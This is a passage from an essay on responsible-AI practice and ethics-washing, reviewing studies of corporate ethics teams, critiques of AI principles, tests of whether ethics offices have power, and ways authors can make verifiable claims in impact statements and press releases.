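The Stanford panel can hold up a grant, but an ethics team inside a company may have no comparable power. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had created templates, designed training and coached data scientists individually, but the data scientists mostly ignored all this. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filling in a template skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

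When Nahar and colleagues asked another data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate such concerns with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe. They observed only one organisation and weren't allowed to record the meetings.

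Requiring people to fill in an assessment makes it more likely that they will, but they may still not think about it. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Nahar and colleagues later met practitioners whose employers did require assessments, and many of them found the process bureaucratic.

To see whether vivid examples would help, Nahar and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to write short stories about how a practitioner's own system could cause harm. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it. This story doesn't involve race or gender, and the software's developer might never have thought of it.

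The researchers tested the program with 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates of responsible AI. Each completed part of a Microsoft assessment for one of their own projects without any stories, then another part with either vivid or generic stories, assigned at random. People who read generic stories spent 8.3 minutes on the second part, compared with 7.5 on the first. Those who read vivid stories spent 16.6 minutes, up from 5.4, and added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for those who read generic ones.

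One participant, who worked on software that generates code, first said that societal harms in his area were very low. After reading the stories, he accepted that his system might work less well for code written by people who don't use English.

Participants could ask for more stories, so they may have spent some of the extra time reading. A researcher was also present, and people may think harder when watched. More importantly, a longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that the vivid stories were sometimes too dramatic, and a team that prepares for an unlikely disaster could neglect a common error.

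Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything differently, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or having experts review data. Of the three who had read generic stories, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention and one had plans. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

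Reviewers can also draw researchers' attention to ethics. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* quotes a participant who started thinking seriously about ethics only after most of a manuscript's reviewers raised the subject. The study was finished by then, but the researcher could apply the lesson to the next one.

People who already care about fairness still need resources to act on it. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind described what got in their way. One spent two years downloading data by hand because the law didn't allow automatic collection. Another struggled to find medical experts to label scans, even when offering $75 or $100 an hour. A third tried to ensure fair pay for workers in different countries,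 but the company supplying the workers kept the exact figures confidential.

Reviewers' habits can be an obstacle too. Someone building a dataset on a subjective question, such as whether a joke is offensive, may want to preserve disagreement between people from different backgrounds, but reviewers may treat low agreement as a sign of poor data. A conference that asks authors to take fairness seriously could therefore still make fair datasets harder to publish, unless its reviewers know what one might look like.

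### When talk comes before action

So far, the evidence suggests that money, good data and vivid examples change behaviour more than general principles do. But some scholars think that what an organisation says can improve its conduct even when the two don't yet match.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that managers can help bring about the organisation they want by describing it, because the description raises expectations and gives people something to work towards. They add that if critics condemned every gap between words and conduct, companies would learn to promise only what they already do.

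Suppose the mood team announced that it wanted its model to work equally well for every accent. A new engineer might take this seriously and ask for five days to run the tests. For that hope to change what the team does, the team must admit that it hasn't reached the goal, and someone who controls the schedule must be willing to give her the five days. Nahar and colleagues observed an organisation where the governance team had many aspirations while the data scientists were working to client deadlines.

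The argument is also hard to disprove, because supporters can say that any unfulfilled aspiration without a deadline needs more time.

The social theorist Jon Elster made a different argument, based partly on his studies of assemblies that wrote constitutions. He described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy", which works even on people who have no wish to improve. Someone arguing in public usually has to appeal to the common good, whatever her real motives. If her principle suits her interests too perfectly, listeners become suspicious, so she may have to give something up to be believed. She will also find it embarrassing to abandon the principle later, when it becomes inconvenient.

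For example, the mood team might win a hospital's business by declaring that no employer should use mood scores to discipline staff. If a call centre then offered more money for exactly that use, the team would have to turn it down or look dishonest. But the declaration has this effect only if it excludes something, the hospital remembers it, and the team cares what the hospital thinks. The invented impact statement excludes nothing, so it wouldn't hold the team back. Even a clear principle may not last, as when Google dropped its list of excluded uses.

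A written commitment can also help people who want to object. McNamara and colleagues note that a code can give employees a reason to refuse to do something unethical, and some of the diversity workers whom Sara Ahmed interviewed used published commitments in much this way. But *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) points out that codes such as the ACM's often lack guidance people can act on. When an engineer objects by citing a vague principle, her manager may cite the same principle against her.

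She also needs to take her objection to someone who can stop the project, and to be able to do so without losing her job. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to the cheating software, but they raised it with managers rather than the authorities. The European Research Council has a stronger arrangement for projects with complex ethical issues. According to Waeiss and colleagues, the safeguards that researchers propose become part of their grant contract, so the funder can enforce them.

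### A trial of ethics statements

The most useful missing study would randomly assign different kinds of ethics statement to research teams and then see what happened to the research. Cowgill and colleagues have already shown that researchers can assign engineers to different conditions and judge what they build. A funder could do something similar with real projects. It would first ask every team for a detailed research plan, and then randomly ask each one for:

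- no ethics statement;
- a statement in the team's own words;
- a statement that matches each risk with a specific change to the research;
- the same statement, followed by a discussion with a panel that can delay the money.

Two years later, assessors who didn't know which group each team had been in would compare the original plan with the data, code and papers, looking for changes such as an extra test, a different dataset or an abandoned application. The funder would know about every project it had supported, so the assessors could also count those that never led to a paper. They would have to judge whether each change reduced a risk, since a team could easily add a pointless test.

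The trial would need about 400 teams, with 100 in each of four groups. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% of teams would make a worthwhile change without a statement and 25% would do so after meeting a panel. Stanford took five years to review just over 160 proposals, so several funders would probably have to cooperate. A large conference could find enough authors in a single year, but their research would be nearly finished, so the assessors would have to look for changes in their next projects.

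Some people will object to funding risky research without an ethics review just to provide a comparison. The funder could send the most dangerous proposals straight to the panel and randomise only the rest. Most funders don't require such a review, so the teams without one would be no worse off than they are now.

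## Is the charge of ethics-washing fair, and how can a reader test it?

Nobody has run such a trial, so anyone who suspects a company or research team of ethics-washing has to judge from outside, usually with little evidence. Critics also disagree about whether to blame companies, ethical principles, academic researchers or the technology itself.

### Are ethical principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that the principles companies and governments publish mean too little, that the industry around them ignores ethics, and that there is no penalty for breaking them. To illustrate the first point, he cites a declaration that calls for AI to promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures". Munn points out that the same computers that help people communicate also add to the carbon emissions that harm other animals. He thinks the principles are dangerous as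 well as useless, because they use up money and expertise that could go to something better.

His evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. He cites the experiment in which McNamara and colleagues found no significant effect from the ACM's code of ethics, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. He also cites interviews in which everyone called ethics important but nobody said their development work took it into account. That result is striking, but the interviews covered only five companies that develop AI.

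Munn's alternatives also rely on principles. He recommends "AI justice", although he includes justice in his own list of contested terms. He also recommends audits, and one of his examples is a framework for checking whether a system matches its developer's principles. Someone has to decide what an auditor should look for, including which errors matter and to whom. Munn doesn't estimate how much money goes into writing principles, or show that it would otherwise pay for audits. His criticisms do show that principles achieve little if nobody turns them into requirements and enforces them.

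In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) argues that companies can easily misuse ethics because it so often consists of general principles about what an individual ought to do. He borrows an example from Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners had very different beliefs but could usually agree on what to do in a particular case. They began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind their decisions.

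Van Maanen would therefore start with questions about a particular situation. He adapts three from the philosopher Raymond Geuss and adds the last one himself:

- Who is doing what to whom, and for whose benefit?
- When is the right time to act?
- What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate, and how does the proposed action relate to that?
- With whom should one ask and answer these questions?

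Asking who benefits from the invented mood model means considering the call centre that would buy its scores and the people who would be scored. The team mentions neither in its impact statement.

Van Maanen would also replace the word "ethics" with "politics", which he thinks companies would find harder to use for publicity. That is doubtful, since companies already advertise participation and diverse perspectives. The commission is also an awkward example for an argument against relying on principles. It later wrote the Belmont Report, whose three principles still guide research on human subjects, so people can evidently reason from cases and also write useful principles.

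### Ethics bashing

Bietti agrees that companies misuse ethics, but she objects to "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing moral reasoning along with the misuse. In a longer version of her argument, published in the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she attributes ethics bashing to critics who misunderstand ethics as a rival to law and politics, as a formal method that anyone can use for any purpose, or as an ivory-tower pastime. But someone who says that Google should obey laws instead of writing principles still needs moral reasons for preferring one law to another.

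Bietti uses surveillance to show what moral reasoning can contribute. Some people object to it because those who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely, but they might accept uses of data that widen people's opportunities. Others object because it leads to discrimination, and they might be satisfied with safeguards against that. Still others think secretly watching people is disrespectful in itself and might want to ban nearly all of it. People who agree only that surveillance "feels creepy" can't choose between these policies until they work out what is wrong with it.

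Bietti's defence of moral philosophy doesn't extend to most corporate ethics. She argues that moral reasoning loses much of its value when an employer puts the main question off limits. Suppose a company asks its ethicist to make a facial recognition system as accurate for black people as for white people, but doesn't allow her to ask whether the police should use the system at all. The company has then settled the more important question without her. Bietti thinks the scope of the ethicist's job matters more than how good her intentions are.

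Bietti also worries that real improvements can distract people from larger problems. Facebook set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to rule on disputed posts. The board may well make those decisions fairer, but in her view it also leaves Facebook free to keep developing the News Feed algorithms that determine which posts people see.

Van Maanen accepts Bietti's distinction between moral reasoning and what companies do with it. But he suspects that if companies can misuse ethics so easily, something may be wrong with the ethics too. He also holds academics partly responsible for how companies use academics' lists of principles. His criticism is fair when a list is so vague that any company could sign it. But companies can misuse statistics and safety benchmarks too, and few people would give those up for that reason.

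Bietti's standard may be too demanding in one respect. An ethicist who can't question a product's purpose may still find an error that would have led to wrongful arrests. Her employer deserves credit for fixing it, as long as the company doesn't present her work as evidence that the product should exist.

### Academics, critics and users

McFadden and Alvarez (2024), in *Performative Ethics From Within the Ivory Tower*, direct the charge of ethics-washing at academic research on AI ethics, including well-intentioned work. They argue that when researchers "discover" discrimination in a model, the blame shifts from the people who built it to a mysterious black box. They also complain that authors mention racism or intersectionality (how different kinds of disadvantage combine) without engaging with either. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) makes the related complaint that scholars in the field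 rarely argue for prohibiting a technology outside narrow contexts.

A reader can test part of the charge by imagining a paper without its sentences about racism. If its question, data and conclusions would stay the same, those sentences were probably decoration. But McFadden and Alvarez also believe that a truly equitable society would have to abolish capitalism, patriarchy and other systems of oppression, and almost any technical project falls short of that. A correction that keeps some innocent people out of jail does change practice. A critic can reasonably call the change too small, but that is a different complaint from ethics-washing.

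Harcourt warns that people who criticise AI may be flattering themselves, which he calls "us-washing". They load their own faults onto AI, much as a community loads its sins onto a scapegoat, and feel purified. He remembers a notice on a railway station till that told staff to "smile when you give change". He argues that nobody should be surprised that people have built chatbots that commiserate, since they were already ordering one another to smile. He holds customers partly responsible too, because their appetite for this kind of service helped create it.

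This is a useful warning for critics, but Harcourt's "we" includes people with very different amounts of power. The cashier didn't write the notice, and a caller who enjoys cheerful service is less responsible for the mood model than the company that decides to score her.

Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, reject the idea of responsible use as an "untenable middle ground", where people recognise the harms of AI but still leave room for using it. They point out that a real need, such as for medical advice, doesn't prove that a chatbot meets it. They also ask how people who say they use these tools carefully could know that they are safe.

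As a remedy, Bender and Muldowney suggest that people first stop treating "AI" as one thing. For example, journalists have long used software that turns scanned pages into text, but its usefulness is not a reason to use chatbots. They then want people to examine their values by asking what need a tool meets, whether something else could meet it, and whether the result outweighs the ethical problems.

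These are good questions, but answering them honestly could lead back to the middle ground. A journalist might conclude that a particular tool's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for a particular task, and that seems to be responsible use. Bender and Muldowney's argument is stronger against people who defend "responsible use" in general without identifying a tool, a task or a drawback.

Bender and Muldowney also treat some disagreement as a symptom of discomfort. When people warn that uncompromising criticism will put others off, Bender and Muldowney interpret this as "This makes me uncomfortable". The people giving the warning may be uncomfortable, but they could still be right.

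### Where the accusation goes wrong

People who accuse a company of ethics-washing are often guessing at its motives. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) avoid this in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* by defining the term only in terms of an organisation's behaviour. For example, a company has tested for bias even if it did so only because it feared a scandal.

The accusation can also become impossible to disprove. A critic can say that a company without an ethics team doesn't care about ethics, and that a company with one wants the publicity. If the team criticises a product, the critic can say the company is trying to look credible, and if the team stays quiet, that the company must have silenced it. Phan and colleagues think that critics have "fairly" interpreted ethics boards, teams and research funding as attempts to turn ethics into a form of capital or to capture researchers. That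 may be true of many of them, but a critic should be able to describe what would change her mind. Herzog and colleagues write that in ethics-washing, a researcher's conclusions won't significantly affect whether anyone adopts the technology, which suggests one test. If an ethicist advises against a product and the company drops it for that reason, the accusation fails.

Perhaps the most serious problem with the accusation is that, as Biddle and colleagues note, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics isn't ethics-washing. Suppose two companies sell mood models that misread a quarter of callers with strong accents. One publishes this figure and promises to improve it, while the other publishes nothing. If the figure hasn't improved a year later, a journalist can accuse the first company of breaking its word, but she has nothing to quote against the second. Managers at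 both companies may conclude that it is safer to publish nothing.

Journalists can reduce this risk by asking both companies for the same figures and giving a refusal as much attention as a bad result. A company that is innocent of ethics-washing can still treat people badly.

### How to tell whether an ethics office has power

Many companies advertise an ethics office, and Biddle and colleagues developed their definition to help outsiders tell whether such an office does anything. They call an office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. Such an office may have sincere staff who give thoughtful advice that nobody follows.

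Their answer depends on power, which they describe as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Drawing on a theory of organisations from 1971, they set three conditions for an office to have it:

- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, such as how users and regulators will react to a product.
- The organisation can't easily replace it, for example because its staff understand both ethics and engineering.
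- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that closing it would quickly and substantially disrupt the organisation's main work.

They argue that Google's short-lived council would have failed this test, because engineers could have ignored its advice and closing it would have disrupted very little.

An office that holds up risky products slows the main work, so closing it might make the company run faster. Under the condition about disruption, a strict office could therefore count as powerless unless something forces the company to keep it. Biddle and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they expect ethics offices to have power when customers, governments or people the company depends on insist on ethical conduct. If a law forbids the release of a product without the office's approval, for example, closing the office would stop the release.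 Where no such pressure exists, it may be simpler to ask whether the company would have made different decisions without the office.

Biddle and colleagues also list questions for journalists, auditors and other investigators. The table gives some evidence that would help answer them.

| What to find out | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine ethics office? | Its charter, the specific requirements it has given engineers, and a confidential way to report problems |
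| Does it have power? | Rules about which projects need its approval, projects it has refused or changed, and signs that other departments follow its decisions |
| Can it monitor the company, and can others monitor it? | Its budget, its staff numbers compared with those of the AI teams, who assesses it, and whether employees may criticise the company in public |

The questions about monitoring matter because a powerful office can still fail. It may be too small to watch a large company, or it may waive its own rules when a deadline is close. In the worst case, wrongdoers take control of it and use its power to cover up misconduct.

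An ethics office that has never refused a project may be weak, or it may be so strong that teams fix their proposals before submitting them. The Stanford review panel, for example, refused no projects in its first year but got some teams to revise their plans. A record of what teams changed would therefore be more useful than a count of refusals.

Outsiders may struggle to get these documents, but they can look for public records, interview employees, or write to the company. Biddle and colleagues argue that an organisation that advertises its commitment to ethics is obliged to answer serious questions about it. If it replies with evidence that the office is genuine and has power, outsiders have good reason to believe it. If it sends a link to marketing material or doesn't reply, they have reason to suspect ethics-washing. A poor reply or silence isn't proof, since an organisation may take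 ethics seriously and still handle enquiries badly. Van Maanen thinks companies' websites reveal little about whether the companies follow their principles.

### Five questions to ask about a commitment

Most commitments don't come with an ethics office to investigate. But a reader can ask the same five questions about a sentence in a paper and a policy at a large company:

1. What exactly did they promise? If nobody can describe a way to break the promise, it probably has little content.
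2. Who can check it? An outsider needs access to the evidence, and preferably doesn't depend on the company for money.
3. What did it cost? Lost sales, delays and extra tests are better evidence than words, because a careless team would have avoided them.
4. What did they change or stop because of it? The best evidence is a comparison of what they did before and after.
5. What happens if they break it? They might have to pay a fine, lose a contract or explain themselves in public.

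The answers don't add up to a score, because how demanding a promise is doesn't determine whether it protects people. The most important question is whether anything changed. When a reader can't observe that, the other answers help her estimate how likely a change is.

Microsoft's principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which Green quotes, does badly on most of these questions. It could mean that a system should approve men and women at the same rate, or that it should make equally few mistakes about them, so nobody can check it without first choosing a measure. The principle also took little effort to write and sets no penalty for violating it.

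Whether Microsoft changed anything because of the principle is a separate question. Bietti quotes Microsoft's description of an Office of Responsible AI that sets rules and works with teams across the company. If that office has delayed a product because it worked badly for some group of people, Microsoft has done more than the principle requires. A reader could find out only by asking about the office's decisions, but Bietti reported in 2021 that Microsoft's AI ethics board didn't disclose the reasons for its decisions. The principle alone is neither a reason to credit Microsoft nor evidence of ethics-washing.

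IBM made a more specific commitment in June 2020, when it announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. Customers would notice if IBM put the software back on sale, although they couldn't see every private contract. IBM gave up whatever the software would have earned, but outsiders can't easily tell how much that was. Bietti attributes the decision to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. That is a reason to doubt the power of the process, but IBM still changed its practice by withdrawing the product.

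It is harder to say whether IBM kept its word. In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics platform that would match faces for police and immigration officials. IBM said that it still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform wasn't for mass surveillance. On a narrow reading, the contract is consistent with the 2020 announcement, because software built for one government's databases isn't general-purpose. But someone who welcomed the announcement could reasonably have thought that IBM would no longer help the police recognise faces, and would see the contract as a breach. No outside body was responsible for deciding between these readings. A definition of "general-purpose" in the announcement might have settled the matter.

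## What can authors, reviewers and conferences do?

Authors can often avoid disputes like the one over IBM's promise by writing a slightly longer sentence that readers can check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommend making "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. They compare AI with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep aircraft safe, not because of its publicity.

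For the author of a paper, making verifiable claims mostly means:

- replacing a value word with the act it stands for;
- naming who did it and where a reader can check;
- reporting what the team changed or abandoned;
- separating the benefits the team observed from those it hopes for;
- writing "we did not assess this" where that is true.

### Rewriting an impact statement

Suppose a team has trained software to find people in drone photographs. Its impact statement (another invention) runs:

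> Our detector will help rescue teams save lives. We carefully considered the ethical implications of this work. We collected a diverse dataset in a responsible way. Like any computer vision method, ours carries a risk of misuse. We urge users to deploy it responsibly.

The opening sentence presents a hope as a fact. The team could write instead:

> The detector found 455 of the 500 people (91%) in our test photographs, which we took from a drone in summer. We hope it will shorten searches, but no rescue team has used it.

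A reader can now see what the team measured and how far that is from saving a life. The new version is less exciting, which puts authors at a disadvantage when they compete for attention and money.

"We carefully considered the ethical implications" could describe a year's work or a passing thought. The team could replace it with an account of what it did:

> Before we took any photographs, the second author discussed our plan with two members of a mountain rescue team. They told us that many searches begin at dusk, so we added 300 photographs in poor light. Appendix B contains notes from the meeting.

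The extra photographs are the best evidence that the meeting mattered, because a reader can look for them in the dataset.

The sentence about a "diverse" and "responsible" dataset becomes:

> The people in the photographs are 60 paid volunteers aged 19 to 45. Their consent form, in Appendix C, says that the photographs will be used to train software to find people from the air. We did not assess whether the detector works for children, or whether its accuracy varies with skin colour.

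The old wording hid the fact that sixty adults under 46 are not a very diverse group. A rescue team now knows what to test before relying on the detector.

The remark about misuse is true of every method in the field. A more useful version describes this one:

> The detector could help someone hunt people who are hiding. We therefore removed 400 training photographs of volunteers running or hiding. In a separate test, the detector then found 41% of hiding people, down from 78%. It will also miss more lost people who hide, and anyone with similar photographs could reverse the change.

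Jackson and Scott criticised a real set of rescue images for including pictures like these. Some readers will think the team was wrong to remove such pictures, but they can now use the team's own figures to argue about the decision.

Finally, the team can replace its appeal to users with a condition:

> Our licence forbids using the detector to find people in order to arrest, deport or attack them. We cannot monitor how people use it.

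The licence restricts uses rather than users because police often lead searches for missing people. It will have little effect unless someone discovers a breach and acts on it, so the team is right to admit that it can't monitor users.

The new statement is several times as long as the old one, but most of the effort goes into the work it describes. A team that had done none of this work could write a short, honest statement saying that it had consulted no rescuers and had not assessed misuse.

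Specific language can be empty too. A careless team could ask a language model to describe a meeting that never took place, or fill an appendix with platitudes. It could also list 40 things it did not assess, so that nobody notices the two that matter. Authors should list only the omissions that would affect how someone uses the method, and at least one reviewer should read the appendix.

### Finding the limitations

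Authors have to notice what they left out before they can write "we did not assess this". Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, developed a worksheet to help authors notice these gaps, based on interviews and surveys with 30 researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields.

Researchers using the worksheet first list where limitations might have come from, such as a shortage of time, a failed experiment or their choice of dataset. They then look through seven types of limitation, including results that may not hold elsewhere and vulnerability to misuse. The order matters because participants who began with the types tended to fix on the examples given. For each limitation, researchers note what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know, and then they draft the text.

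The first two activities take about 45 minutes and the rest take at least another hour. That is a lot to ask when many NeurIPS authors spent less than an hour on their whole impact statement. There is also little evidence that it helps. Only four people tried a nearly finished version on their own, and all of them were from the developers' institutions or were close collaborators. All four said they felt better prepared to write about their limitations, but nobody tested whether the resulting sections were better than usual.

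The worksheet is meant for the writing stage, when it is too late to change much. Several participants said they would have changed direction if they had thought about limitations earlier, so teams might get more from the worksheet if they used it while planning a project.

ACL and EMNLP have since made limitations sections compulsory, but authors can still write them badly. Smith and colleagues cite two common bad habits: the "confessional", in which authors beg reviewers to forgive their flaws, and the "dismissal", in which they mention a limitation only to play it down. Authors may soon not need to write the section at all. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents find limitations in a paper and another combines their lists. This could alert authors to limitations they had missed, or let them fill the section without thinking.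 The system labels each limitation by its source, for example "Author-stated" or "Inferred". If authors kept those labels in the published paper, readers could tell which limitations the authors had identified and which the system had.

### Responsible-AI research

People who study fairness or safety may assume that their own work can do no harm. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, pointed out that the main conferences on responsible AI did not enforce the kind of requirement that their own community had inspired elsewhere. They proposed that papers in the field include four separate passages:

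- a positionality statement, about how the authors' backgrounds and goals shaped the work;
- ethical considerations, about problems the authors dealt with during the research;
- limitations of the methods;
- adverse impacts that might follow publication.

The proposal illustrates why ethical considerations and adverse impacts need separate passages with a study that pays people to label harmful content. The study may distress those workers, which is an ethical consideration. If the paper recommends the method, other teams may expose more workers to such content, which is an adverse impact. The proposal also advises authors to think of possible harms before remedies, so that they don't mention only the problems they can fix.

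*Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason to keep such questions apart, since solving one problem can make another worse. Protecting research subjects' privacy, for example, may enable research that later invades other people's privacy. In the drone team's case, the volunteers' consent is a good answer to concerns about the volunteers, but it does not protect someone hiding from an attacker.

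In their own adverse impact statement, Olteanu and colleagues admitted that so many requirements might overwhelm researchers and discourage them from thinking seriously about harm. They also acknowledged that the four passages are "not a panacea".

In 2024 the chairs of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, recommended positionality statements, and many more authors began to write them. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) analysed all the conference's positionality statements from 2018 to 2024. It found some thoughtful ones, but also a pattern of authors disclosing their identities without discussing how these affected the research, and little reflection on working in industry. Readers told only that an author is a Brazilian woman have to guess what difference that made, and may fall back on stereotypes. Telling them that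 her employer sells the system she studied gives them a specific reason to check her conclusions.

FAccT has adopted only part of the proposal. ACM FAccT (2026) encourages authors submitting to the 2027 conference to discuss adverse impacts, but the only closing statement it requires is about their use of generative AI. Limitations must go in the main body of the paper, which seems right because they affect what the results mean.

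### Holding authors to promised benefits

Jackson and Scott suggest several ways to discourage authors from promising benefits that never materialize, all of which they say still need testing. The easiest is for conferences to tell reviewers not to take promises of benefits at face value, and to give authors examples of good and bad ones. A reviewer who read that a detector "will help rescue teams" would ask whether any rescue team had tried it. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't achieve much if authors responded by changing "will" to "may".

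Another proposal is a new category of paper, the "outcome review", which would examine whether the promises in earlier papers came true. A team could take every robotics paper from one year that cited search and rescue, and ask the authors and rescue services what had happened since. Researchers who wanted to repeat an old promise could then also cite the review's findings. The work would be slow, and conferences that prize new methods would have to decide to reward it. The team should choose its sample before looking at the results, because a review that picked successful projects could become advertising.

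Under the most ambitious proposal, authors who wrote that a robot "will be useful for search and rescue" would have eight years to add a citation supporting the claim. If they didn't, the publisher would remove the claim or add a sentence from them saying that it had not come true. Adding a sentence is better, because removing the claim would hide that anyone had made it.

Someone would have to track these deadlines, and many authors will have left research before theirs. The rule would also be easy to satisfy with weak evidence. For example, every paper on person detection could cite the 2021 rescue in Poland that Jackson and Scott mention. The evidence should therefore be about the method in the paper, or one clearly based on it.

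They also propose yearly freedom of information requests to US agencies to find out whether the government is misusing the research. These requests might uncover misuse, but agencies can withhold classified information, so finding none would be weak evidence that none occurred.

### Evidence for social claims

Kou and colleagues want authors to defend social claims in the paper itself, as they would defend technical ones. Because machine-learning researchers have few agreed standards for what counts as support, Kou and colleagues propose two research projects. In one, researchers would work with outside experts to collect social claims from papers, sort them into categories and record what evidence people usually give for each. In the other, they would develop tools for presenting that evidence, such as a diagram linking a claim to everything that supports it.

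For the drone team, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The detector finds people in drone photographs | Its accuracy on photographs from new places |
| Rescuers find people sooner with it | Timed searches with and without the detector |
| It saves lives | Survival rates in real searches, compared with similar searches without it |

The team has only part of the evidence for the claim in the top row, because it tested the detector on its own summer photographs. Evidence for the other claims would require partners and money that many university labs lack. Some authors already work to the higher standard. Kou and colleagues point to a conference on innovative applications of AI that has focused for more than three decades on deployed systems with measurable benefits.

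They expect researchers to resist this less than other reforms, because it would give researchers authority in a new area instead of presenting social questions only as limitations to disclose. But researchers could treat the list of accepted kinds of evidence as boxes to fill. For example, they could record a compliment from one friendly rescuer as "field feedback", and the diagram would look complete.

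### Claims that only an outsider can check

Readers can't check a company's claims about how it guards its models the way they can check claims about a published dataset. The 2020 report on verifiable claims made ten recommendations, many of them for such cases. They include audits by third parties, rewards for outsiders who find bias or safety problems, and public money for computing power so that academics can test companies' claims. Small projects could offer rewards too. For example, the drone team could pay a few pounds for each photograph in which its detector misses someone.

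Six years after that report, its first author, Miles Brundage, returned to audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and in January 2026 no one in AI was doing better than this. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels were not yet feasible. The companies that signed the White House accord have since promised to hire auditors, without specifying how much those auditors will be able to see.

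An accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its system. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and an official body to audit the auditors. All this would be expensive, and there aren't yet enough qualified auditors. Without such safeguards, "independently audited" could become another phrase that any company can use. A sceptical reader should ask which system the auditors examined, when, and what they were allowed to see.

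### From the paper to the press release

A careful claim can lose its conditions through a series of small changes before most people read it. The drone team's paper might report that the detector "found 91% of adult volunteers in summer photographs". The abstract shortens this to "finds 91% of people in drone photographs". The university's press release then announces that "AI can find nine in ten missing people", and a newspaper prints the headline "AI drones to rescue lost hikers", although no one has yet used the detector to find a missing person.

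The best evidence about this process comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the original paper. Of the press releases, 40% exaggerated advice to readers. A third of those about correlational studies exaggerated claims of cause and effect, and 36% of those about studies of animals, cells or simulations exaggerated what the results meant for humans.

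When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Yet exaggeration seemed to bring little extra coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) followed it with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. For some of them, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the suggestions and 52% without them, and 55% of press releases received coverage either way. The effect on headlines was small, partly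 because many press releases in the comparison group were already cautious. The trial found no sign that caution reduces coverage, though it could have missed a moderate loss.

Neither study was about AI, but AI researchers describe similar problems. John Gallagher interviewed more than 100 academics who work on AI and machine learning, and the University of Notre Dame reports that they often had to deal with inflated expectations from news coverage.

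Language models can introduce the same kind of error when they summarize papers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models tended to state results more broadly than the researchers had, even when told to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, but authors should still check any summary they publish.

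The simplest remedy is to put the most important condition in the same sentence as the result, starting with the abstract. "Finds 91% of adults in summer photographs" is only slightly longer than the version without conditions, and people who quote it are less likely to drop the condition by accident. Authors can also ask to approve the press release, including its headline. This usually goes wrong when the press office adds a caveat such as "more research is needed", which is true of every study. A useful caveat is about what this study can't show, for example that nobody has tested the detector in a real search.

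### Time, foresight and candour

Reviewers are already short of time. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports a record 985 submissions, 21.3% more than the year before. If three reviewers each spent an extra ten minutes on every paper, that would add nearly 500 hours of work. Conferences can limit the burden by asking for detailed statements only from authors whose work is close to being used. They can also ask reviewers narrower questions that take no training in ethics to answer, such as whether a paper that promises to help rescuers reports any contact with them.

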